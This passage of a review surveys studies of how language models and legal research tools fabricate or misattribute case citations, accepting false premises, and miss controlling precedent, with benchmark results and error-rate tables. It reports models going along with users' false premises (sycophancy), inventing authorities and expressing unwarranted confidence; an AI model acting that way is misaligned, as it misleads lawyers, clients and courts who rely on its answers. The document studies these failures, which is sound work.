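| Declined to give a citation | 10% | 25% | 39% |

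Part of the steep apparent loss of knowledge in the first row comes from the form of the question. The citation in the prompt was enough to identify the Supreme Court, but not to tell which of the 94 trial courts had decided a case.

In the two rows on citations, the error rates for the Supreme Court and the trial courts look alike because Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as a correct response. With refusals left out, GPT-4 gave the correct citation for about 28% of Supreme Court cases, 2% of appeals court cases and fewer than 1 in 200 trial court cases, so it had in effect memorised little more than some famous citations.

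Differences among Supreme Court cases fit this explanation. Errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of the Court's decisions, measured by how central they are in the citation network. Errors were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969 and more common for the oldest and newest cases. But among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers usually consider the most influential.

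Models also gave familiar names when they lacked the answer. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean.

Dahl and colleagues also tested whether a model can confirm that a case exists, which is what Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*. GPT-3.5, then the model behind free ChatGPT, answered yes for nearly every real case, but also for 66% of made-up Supreme Court decisions and 97% of made-up trial court decisions.

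By Dahl and colleagues' own figures, GPT-4 accepted about four in five real cases and rejected at least 93% of the invented ones. This is better than they allow when they attribute its results to a bias towards denying that any case exists. The invented cases had names such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, which may have been easier to spot than the names models make up themselves.

Dahl and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by drawing ten more answers to the same question and counting how many agreed with the first. All four models were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 19 percentage points for GPT-4, 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to them than that of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

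### Questions that contain a false premise

Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT presupposed that supporting cases existed. Dahl and colleagues tested two kinds of false premise. They asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in a case where that judge did not dissent, and they asked in what year a court overruled a Supreme Court decision that had never been overruled.

GPT-4 described the nonexistent dissent in 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals court cases. It supplied a year for the nonexistent overruling 53% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for PaLM 2. Llama 2 almost never accepted the false premises, but its answers often rejected them for a bad reason, stating that the real case or judge did not exist.

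A lawyer who vaguely but wrongly remembers that a decision is no longer good law could therefore have received a date that seemed to confirm the mistake. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

The problem has not disappeared. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, published on the legal site Lawfare in August, Ho and Martin (2026) put judges' questions from an appeals court argument over TikTok to a recent model. Its answers were impressive, and some anticipated points that the government's lawyer reached only after the judges pressed him. But one question rested on an incorrect reading of *Holder*, a key Supreme Court precedent on national security, and the model accepted the false holding and reasoned from it. Ho and Martin were repeating an experiment in which the model was given the briefs and the key precedents, so their model may well have had the text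 that would have exposed the error. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three free models in a different field, data protection law, with yes-or-no questions that paired a real article of a law with the wrong subject. The models agreed with the false pairing in 19% of 52 answers. That looks much better than GPT-4's record, but the false pairings were easier to reject because the instructions offered "unsure" as a possible reply.

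### How often newer models invent cases when drafting

People usually ask a chatbot to write something rather than to cite a randomly chosen case. The Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented cases. Each model had been the default in free ChatGPT at some time between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without a lawyer would most likely have used these versions.

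The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of US opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reporter reference belonged to different cases. One model, for example, cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at a page where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears.

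About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were bad. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The fall in errors is more impressive than it looks, because the better model was also citing more obscure cases, which is harder. Later opinions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. Obscurity alone does not explain the later rise in errors, since the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases but did not make the most errors.

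Damien Charlotin thinks better models explain the recent fall in court cases. He may still be right about 2026, but the free versions of ChatGPT did not improve steadily before then. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the study, Liu and colleagues suggest that a free model should decline legal work it cannot do well or pass it to a stronger model.

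### Naming the cases a court relied on

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) set a much harder task. They turned each of 1,000 recent US opinions into research questions a lawyer might ask. A model then had to name, without search, the authorities the court had cited. The score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. If the court cited 20 cases and the model names 10, one of which is on the court's list, precision is 10%, recall is 5% and F1 is 6.7.

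None of the 21 models averaged more than 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 6.8, while SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, scored 3.8. Size helped a little. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) scored 3.8, and the version with 8 billion scored 1.5.

A real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court did not cite it, and courts choose among many cases that make the same point, so a score of 7 does not mean that the model invented the other 93%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not the only acceptable answers.

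They also report a headline "misleading answer rate" above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. This is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named a specific case instead of expressing uncertainty. It measures how models fail rather than how often, and on that narrower point it is strong evidence for the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues then told three of the smaller models not to guess, and to say so if they could not verify a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B. It barely changed for Mistral-7B. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three. Such an instruction may reduce the number of invented cases, but it is unlikely to produce more real ones.

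Chen and colleagues also supplied a case and asked the models whether it was the right authority. The models did better on this task, scoring from 67 to 96, and Chen and colleagues conclude that checking is easier than recalling. The ranking gives some reason to doubt this, since Mistral-7B, a small model, came first with 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. If most of the supplied cases were wrong, a model could score high by habitually rejecting them, much as GPT-3.5 looked expert on real cases because it habitually said yes.

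### Famous law and obscure law

If rare facts cause the errors, a model should do well on a much-discussed law and badly on a little-known one of the same kind. Alrajeh's study comes close to a controlled test of this. It compares two short data protection statutes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is widely discussed online, and Saudi Arabia's lesser-known Personal Data Protection Law. The study asked three models which article governs a given matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time on the EU law, but gave a wrong article in 60% to 77% of their answers on the Saudi law.

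Asking in Arabic or in English made no consistent difference, so the errors came from the models' limited knowledge of the law, not the language of the question. On the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong answers were within three articles of the right one. The models rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher out of 1 for 91% of their fabricated citations, so these ratings did not help identify fabrications. Free-tier limits cut the study to 372 of 720 planned answers, but a gap this wide would remain even with considerable noise in the results.

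Statutes have fewer and better-known parts than case law, and one study measured how often models get references to each wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to essay questions from the exam. A law graduate then checked every reference to a law or a precedent. Of 441 references to precedents, 295 were wrong (66.9%), compared with 381 of 2,575 references to statutes (14.8%). Some of that gap comes from the study's design, because a third of the prompts included the text of the relevant statutes and none included precedents.

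OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, gave the most references and the most false ones. Without help in the prompt, it made 681 references in 21 answers and got 236 wrong, or about 11 per answer. GPT-4o made 103 and got 12 wrong. Yet law professors gave o3's essays higher marks, 29.8 against 16.2 out of 100, so a reader who judges a draft by how well it reads could trust the one with more false references.

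Results on Thai statutes support the same conclusion. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Only five of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recalled any Thai law without a search tool. Thai statutes differ greatly from American precedent, but the result suggests that newer models still have this problem with little-known law.

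### Why the rates differ so much

The studies divide different errors by different totals.

| Study | Task | What counts as an error | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Draft a legal document | No such case, or name and reference do not match | All case citations in the drafts | 1.23% to about 25% |
| Dahl and colleagues | Answer a question about a given federal case | Answer disagrees with the records | All questions, with refusals as correct | 58% to 88% |
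| Choi and colleagues | Write a bar exam essay | False name, number or quotation | All references to precedents | 66.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Name the cases a court cited | Specific case named in a low-scoring answer | Low-scoring answers only | 89% to nearly 100% |

The biggest difference is who picks the case. A model drafting a document can cite the cases it learned best, and there are usually several well-known decisions for any common proposition. Dahl and colleagues picked the cases at random, and most decisions are obscure. A model could therefore fail most of their questions and still write a brief in which nearly all the cases exist.

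Reported rates depend almost as much on what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the cited cases supported the arguments, so their rates cover only the first of the six questions for a citation. They counted a real case as correct even if it contradicted the draft's claim. Dahl and colleagues also asked about content and found far more errors.

The age of the models explains only some of the spread. LegalCiteBench includes some of the newest models in the table but has the highest figure, because that figure covers only answers that had already failed.

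### What a small rate means for a whole brief

The chance that a document contains at least one bad citation matters most to someone about to file it. If each citation has a chance r of being bad, and the errors are independent, a document with n citations has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of containing at least one bad citation.

A brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched citation at GPT-4o's best error rate, a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate, and a 99.7% chance at the rate of the GPT-3.5 models. Newer models also put more citations into each document, and with 30 citations GPT-5.1's figure would rise to 87%.

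Errors in real drafts are probably not independent. A model that has no good authority for a point is likely to invent several cases for it, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*, where one filing cited six nonexistent decisions. If errors cluster, fewer briefs contain a bad citation than the formula predicts, but the affected briefs contain more. The average number of bad citations stays the same, at about one in every four 20-citation briefs for GPT-4o and 1.3 in each brief for GPT-5.1.

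For a 20-citation brief to have less than a 5% chance of containing a bad citation, a model would need an error rate of about 0.26%, or one citation in 390. That is roughly a fifth of the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues measured.

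## Can search systems find the controlling case?

A model with a search tool does not have to remember cases, but its argument depends on which cases the search returns. If the search for the gym's brief misses *Dunn v. Harbor Baths*, the model will rely on another decision or on its memory. Researchers therefore test the search separately from the writing, which adds its own errors.

### Three ways to search

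Keyword search ranks judgments by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, adds up a score for each query word based on how often it occurs in the judgment. Rare words get more weight, so "locker" counts for more than "court". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula corrects for length so that long judgments do not rank higher merely because they contain more words.

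Embedding search ranks judgments by how close their meaning is to the query's. A neural network converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar numbers. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "purse" with "handbag", which keyword search cannot. Most judgments are too long to convert whole, so developers split them into passages.

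Reranking is a slower second pass over the results of the first search. Embedding search converts the query and each judgment into vectors separately, while a reranker processes them together. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, had a language model judge whether a document met the query's requirements, and used its probability of "yes" rather than "no" as the score. Doing this for millions of judgments would take too long, so a reranker only reorders the candidates from the first search and cannot recover a case that search missed.

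Many systems combine these methods. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting...*, pooled the top 1,000 results from a keyword search with the top 1,000 from an embedding search. On their development data, the pool contained 99.1% of the cases they wanted.

### Recall at k

Recall at k is the share of the controlling cases that appear in the first k results. Suppose a question has three controlling cases and the top ten results contain one of them. Recall at 10 is 1/3, or 33%. Precision at 10, the share of those ten results that are controlling, is 10%. If the second case is in 40th place and the third in 180th, recall at 50 is 67% and recall at 200 is 100%, but someone then has to pick the three cases out of 200 results.

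Some researchers use the word differently. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) also tested searches for housing statutes. They reported how often the top ten results contained at least one right statute and how often they contained all of them. One embedding model scored 50.6% on the first measure and 24.4% on the second. The three-case example would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In law the stricter measure is often the relevant one, since the missing case may have overruled the other two.

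### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Suppose the gym's lawyer searches for "watch stolen from gym locker". An Ohio decision about a watch stolen from a gym locker matches every word, but it does not bind a Massachusetts judge. The binding case, *Dunn*, is about a bather's purse at a public bath. The Ohio decision would rank just as high if a higher court had reversed it, because a reversal would not change its text.

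Real searches go wrong in similar ways. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), a user asked about an ex-partner who kept entering their home, and two of the best systems tested returned a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's home without permission. In *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024), a keyword search for a precedent on poor answers to written questions, in a lawsuit involving a company called Elk Run, ranked the wrong case first. That case contained the words "Elk Run" 45 times.

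Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between questions and the passages that answer them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for questions from the US bar exam, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 for two older tests that use judges' own text as the query. Judges often summarise a case's rule before citing it, so those queries already contain some of the answer's words. A client's description of what happened gives a search engine far fewer matching words.

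### What the main benchmarks found

The table describes the main tests. According to *When Machines Speak* (2026), LePaRD contains 4.3 million US federal citations and uses judges' quotations as its answers. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on tasks from Korean courts' work. COLIEE is an annual competition in legal text processing.

| Test | Input | Right answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLERC (2024) | About 300 words of a US federal opinion, with one citation removed | The case in the missing citation | 2,851 queries, 1.84 million cases |
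| LePaRD (2024) | The text before a quotation in a US federal opinion | The passage the judge quoted | 10,000 to 50,000 candidate passages |
| Bar Exam QA (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) | A bar exam question | A passage that supports the correct answer | 3,010 questions, about 857,000 passages |
| COLIEE Task 1 (2026) | A Canadian Federal Court judgment, with citations removed | The cases it cited | 400 queries, 1,848 cases |
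| COLIEE Task 2 (2026) | Part of a decision and one earlier case | The paragraphs of the earlier case that support it | 100 queries |
| CanLegalRAGBench (2026) | A question in lay or legal language | The cases behind an expert's answer | 532 questions, 588 cases |
| TriBench-Ko, precedent task (2026) | Facts and a proposed set of precedents | Whether the set is right | About 420 statements |

The CLERC scores are now out of date. In 2024, keyword search put the missing case in the top ten for 11.7% of queries, and the best ready-made embedding model did so for 9.3%. An embedding model that Hou and colleagues trained on legal text and CLERC examples did so for 23.2%, but it missed the case almost a third of the time even when it returned 1,000 results.

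A search system can raise its score on LePaRD by favoring frequently quoted passages. According to *GuRE* (2025), the 100 most quoted passages in the smallest version of the dataset account for about 17% of the data. A program that returned those 100 for every query would therefore have a recall at 100 of about 17%.

On Bar Exam QA, keyword search put the right passage in the top ten for 5% of questions, and the embedding model E5-large did so for 7%. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write out the legal issues and the rules that might apply, and added this text to the query. The rates rose to about 11% for keyword search and 16% for E5-large. The added text helps because it restates a story about people in the kind of language judges use.

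The best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose in COLIEE's case search from 33.5 out of 100 in 2025 (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*) to 42.2 in 2026, when Ngo and colleagues won. Their precision and recall were both about 42%, so more than half of the cases they returned were wrong and they missed more than half of the right ones.

The first stage of the search did better than the final score suggests, with recall of about 45% in the top ten and 85% in the top 200. But 200 cases is more than a tenth of the 1,848-case collection, and a lawyer's database holds millions. The 2026 collection was also smaller than the 2025 one, which had 2,159 cases, so an easier test may explain part of the gain.

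Part of the winning method would not help a lawyer. Ngo and colleagues discarded every candidate that also appeared as a query, because the queries in this dataset seldom cite one another. That pattern comes from how the organisers built the test. The method also removed cases decided after the query, which would make sense outside this test too.

In COLIEE's second case-law task, the system is given the right case and must find the supporting paragraphs in it. The best official F1 in 2026 was 49.0. Alshehri and colleagues scored 34.3 after telling their models to choose a single paragraph, although the test averaged almost three correct paragraphs per query. When they later allowed several choices and changed nothing else, their score rose to 55.5, above the winning score.

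TriBench-Ko also leaves out the search. It gives the model a proposed set of precedents and asks for a yes-or-no answer. This was the hardest of its four tasks, with an average F1 of 53.4 across 13 models. The best model, gpt-5.4, was right 78% of the time under strict scoring, which on some items required correct answers to every variation of the question.

The models did worst on items designed to test whether they detect a missing precedent. Their average accuracy was 33%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%. They seem to have treated incomplete sets as complete. These items come from only ten sets of facts, so the 33% figure is rough. The error matters because a model that doesn't detect that the controlling case is missing has nothing to prompt another search.

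### Searching more than once

The simplest form of repeated search has the model draft an answer, add the draft to the query and search again. The draft usually shares more words with the judgments than the question does. Zhao and colleagues tried three rounds of this with several embedding models. Their best system used this method with Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and reached a recall at 10 of 46%, compared with 19% for keyword search.

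Most of that gap comes from the embedding models. Averaged over all the models and chunk sizes, a single embedding search did only slightly worse than three rounds. Keyword search did far worse than embeddings here, although it had beaten the ready-made embedding models on CLERC. The embedding models here are newer than those tested on CLERC, and the questions are worded more like an ordinary person's than a judge's.

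Newer systems let a model decide what to look for next. In *Legal-R1* (2026), one agent plays the lawyer and requests statutes or precedents. A second agent runs the searches and returns short summaries, which include each precedent's key facts, court level and outcome, and the first agent can then ask for more.

Searching more does not ensure that a model finds current law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reviews agents that learned to search through trial and reward, and reports that none of their training enforced consistency over time across legal queries. If a model searches with a draft answer that states a rule a court has since overruled, the search will probably return more cases that apply the old rule.

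### What the answer keys measure

CLERC, LePaRD and the first COLIEE task treat whatever a court cited as the correct answer. This lets researchers build large labeled datasets without paying lawyers to do the labeling. But, as in *LegalCiteBench*, a system gets no credit for finding a sound precedent that the court did not cite.

To check how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues had experts review the results of the four best systems on 30 questions. The experts accepted many cases that had counted as wrong under the key. A measure that rewards placing relevant cases near the top rose for all four systems. Recall fell for most of them because each newly accepted case lengthened the list of cases to find. The order of the systems hardly changed, so the keys are more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how good any of them is.

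A more basic problem is that a court may cite a case that does not bind it. An answer key built from citations would count as correct the merely persuasive federal ruling in *Martino v. Barnett*, the vacated opinion that the Ninth Circuit cited in *Hart v. Massanari*, and any case that a court cited only to distinguish it.

Answer keys written by people do not solve this problem. For 1,815 of the 3,010 questions in Bar Exam QA, the right passage is an explanation from a commercial exam workbook, which has no legal authority. Zhao and colleagues included the user's province in their questions, but acknowledge that their evaluation largely did not account for how much weight each court's decisions carry as precedent or whether the cases were still current. Three Korean attorneys checked TriBench-Ko's labels, including whether the authorities were appropriate under Korean law, but the models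 only had to judge whether the proposed cases were relevant.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) compares eight earlier datasets, including CLERC, LePaRD and COLIEE, and finds that none uses real queries. Its own queries average about nine words, compared with 300 in CLERC. High scores on long extracts from judgments may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system handles the short searches that lawyers type.

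### Searching for authority

The decision that overrules a precedent may be about quite different facts. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) shows why a better measure of similarity cannot guarantee that a search will find it. A search that returns five results will miss the overruling decision if five other documents resemble the query more closely.

Bacellar tested search systems on 122 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later one overruled the earlier. Embedding search succeeded for 17% of the pairs and keyword search for 89%. Keyword search probably did well because a court that overrules a case usually names it and discusses it at length. A two-step method succeeded for 93%. It finds the older decision, then looks up which later decision replaced it in a record like the one a citator gives lawyers.

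The second step only works if the first step finds the older case. In another test, with 250 artificial legal examples, the first search found the right ruling for 31% of general questions and 100% of questions that included the parties' surnames. So a lawyer who knows a case's name can learn what later happened to it, but a client who can only describe a problem may never find the case.

Some systems already score cases for authority, but not for whether they are binding. Alshehri and colleagues used the number of times other cases had cited a decision, which added 1.1 points to their F1. That number measures how well known a decision is, and it suits a test whose right answers are the cases that courts cite. *Legal-R1* combines similarity with a score for the deciding court's authority, because similar cases may come from courts with little authority.

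Neither score depends on which court is hearing the new case. *Dunn* binds a judge in Boston but not one in Portland, so no single score for *Dunn* can be right for both. Restricting the search by place solves part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues did this for housing statutes by searching only the law of the state in question. For case law, the filter would also have to include US Supreme Court decisions on federal questions and exclude decisions that were no longer good law on the relevant date.

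*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) finds that search systems do not yet distinguish binding from non-binding decisions in a usable form. It proposes that these systems record each ruling as a legal event, with its date and the jurisdiction it affects. When no authoritative source confirms that a ruling changed the law, the system should flag the question for a lawyer instead of settling it silently.

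## Do research tools that search case law still get precedent wrong?

Westlaw and LexisNexis subscribers can type a question in ordinary English and get a written answer with links to cases. These products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search the publisher's own collection and write from the results. Because the links lead to real documents, an invented case is much less likely than with a chatbot that answers from memory. The tools still get precedent wrong, often by citing a real decision for something it does not support. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test, which put questions to three commercial products in spring 2024. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of answers contained a false statement or relied on a source that did not support the answer.

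### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose the gym member whose watch disappeared asks such a tool whether the Boston gym has to pay. The tool can only find what is in its collection, so errors can start there. A collection of case law includes decisions that courts later overruled, and it can even take in false text. When Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, both Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. According to UNC Law Library, both replaced the text with an image within a few days.

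The tool then turns the question into a search, and the question may not mention the legal issue that decides it. One bar exam question in the test was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, found material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A search on the gym member's case could go wrong in the same way if it looked for theft law instead of the duties of a business that lends lockers.

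These tools rank documents largely by similarity to the query. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It described *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge. The order probably looked like a close match because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in about 900 words.

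The tool selects passages from the top results and gives them to the model with the question. A passage can mislead once it is separated from the rest of the law. For example, a 2010 decision that is still good law might summarise the rule in *Dunn*. If a court overruled *Dunn* in 2019, the summary would be out of date, but a citator would not flag the 2010 case. Lexis+ AI made this kind of error with a real case that described the abortion ruling in *Casey*.

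The model should base its answer on the retrieved passages, but it may instead apply a general rule it saw many times in training, even when the passages contain an exception. It can also misread the passages, for instance by reporting a party's argument as the court's ruling. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. The false rule seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had returned.

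The last step is to attach the citations. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added them after writing the answer and left out citations to any case that KeyCite, its citator, had marked with a red flag. That would explain why they repeatedly saw uncited claims based on overruled cases. In one answer, the tool stated a rule correctly and cited a case for it, then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception came from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. A lawyer checking the answer would have had no link to follow for the exception, the part most likely to be false.

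### How the 2024 test worked

Magesh and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their questions before running them, so they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused them access to that tool three times and granted it only after they released their first results. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 the questions without a search tool.

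The 202 questions fell into four groups. Eighty were general research questions, including bar exam problems. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for example because circuits disagreed or a court had overruled a case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

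The graders judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. The table shows how the definitions apply to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
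| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents that the search supplied. Magesh and colleagues also required the documents to be legally applicable. An answer about a gym in Maine that summarised *Dunn* perfectly but treated it as the governing authority would be misgrounded, because *Dunn* is not Maine law. The definition therefore covers most of the six questions. One false statement makes the whole answer hallucinated, but a true answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct.

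Three people with legal training graded the answers. A fourth graded a sample of 48 using only the written instructions and gave the same final label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement for legal judgments, but the graders disagreed on about one answer in seven, so differences of a few percentage points between products mean little.

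### What the test found

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 41% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 19% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column, mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated nearly half the time, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves, so it had little relevant material for many of the questions.

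Westlaw's answers were the longest, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, roughly 31% of its answers would have contained one, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. The actual figure was 44%, so length explains less than half of the difference between the two tools.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. GPT-4 was at some disadvantage because it was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", while the commercial tools were free to decline to answer. When they did answer, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

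Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions that depended on place or time, but were also high for general research questions. The tools did best on questions with false premises, which had often fooled GPT-4 in tests by Dahl and colleagues. Lexis+ AI, for example, pointed out that a question about a time limit in the False Claims Act did not account for a later amendment by Congress. The grading raised these scores a little, because on these questions alone the graders accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

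Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool retrieved, but not which passages it gave to the model. They compared the documents with the answers to identify likely causes of the hallucinations. Many answers had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
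| The source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors seem to have come more often from its search, while Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misread them. A better search engine alone would therefore have fixed few of Westlaw's errors. These percentages are rough, since Lexis+ AI hallucinated in only about 34 of 202 answers (17%).

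The overall rates also do not measure how often lawyers get a bad answer in practice. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because those call for research, and only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The test does establish that RAG had not solved the problem, although some of the vendors' marketing implied that it had.

### What vendors mean by "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link should lead to a real document, not that the document supports the sentence beside it. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question. After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and stated the narrower meaning more openly: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal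 citations are hallucination-free".

Thomson Reuters was less consistent in how it used "hallucination". One of its executives appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and claimed that RAG reduced them "to nearly zero". Another defined it as plausible answers that are completely false. Neither definition covers a correct answer supported by the wrong case, or a mostly correct answer that misstates one holding.

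Both companies have continued to contrast their products with general chatbots. Wellen (2025), a LexisNexis vice president, responded to a brief that contained false quotations by writing that generative AI "is only as reliable as the systems it's built on". Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* credits professional tools built on collections such as Westlaw with "over 95% accuracy". That is the company's own figure, and even if it is right, its meaning depends on what the company counted. If 95% of statements are correct and each answer contains ten, only about 60% of answers will be free of errors, assuming errors are independent.

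The products that Magesh and colleagues tested have changed since, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. In August 2025, Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal, which it promoted as "agentic", meaning that the model can plan and carry out several research steps by itself. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* cautions that May 2024, when Magesh and colleagues updated their paper, "may be light-years ago" in artificial intelligence. The 2024 rates are therefore evidence about how such tools fail, but they don't measure how often the current products do.

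Outsiders have had trouble evaluating the newer tools. *LLM Agents in Law (2026)*, a survey of these tools, relies mainly on public material such as press releases, product documentation and vendors' websites for its account of commercial products. The researchers warn that this account may be incomplete because they could not independently verify the vendors' claims.

### Three legal tools and ChatGPT against lawyers

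*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a much more favourable result. It compared four products with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage are sold for legal research, and the fourth product was ChatGPT with web search. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from a separate US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any research tool that did not include generative AI.

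Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of each score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) 40%, and whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client 10%. At least two graders scored each answer, and Vals AI averaged their scores.

The three legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They beat ChatGPT by an average of six points on authoritativeness, which suggests that a curated collection helps more with finding good sources than with reaching the right answer. ChatGPT did better on sources only when a question needed the latest information.

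The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, but they lost some points because their short answers often left out something in the reference answer. They also beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to the lawyers' better grasp of context, their judgment and their handling of complex questions that involve several jurisdictions.

Vals AI reports that the AI products in the study beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. These margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the total scores put them only 5 to 9 points ahead. The total scores are probably safer to use.

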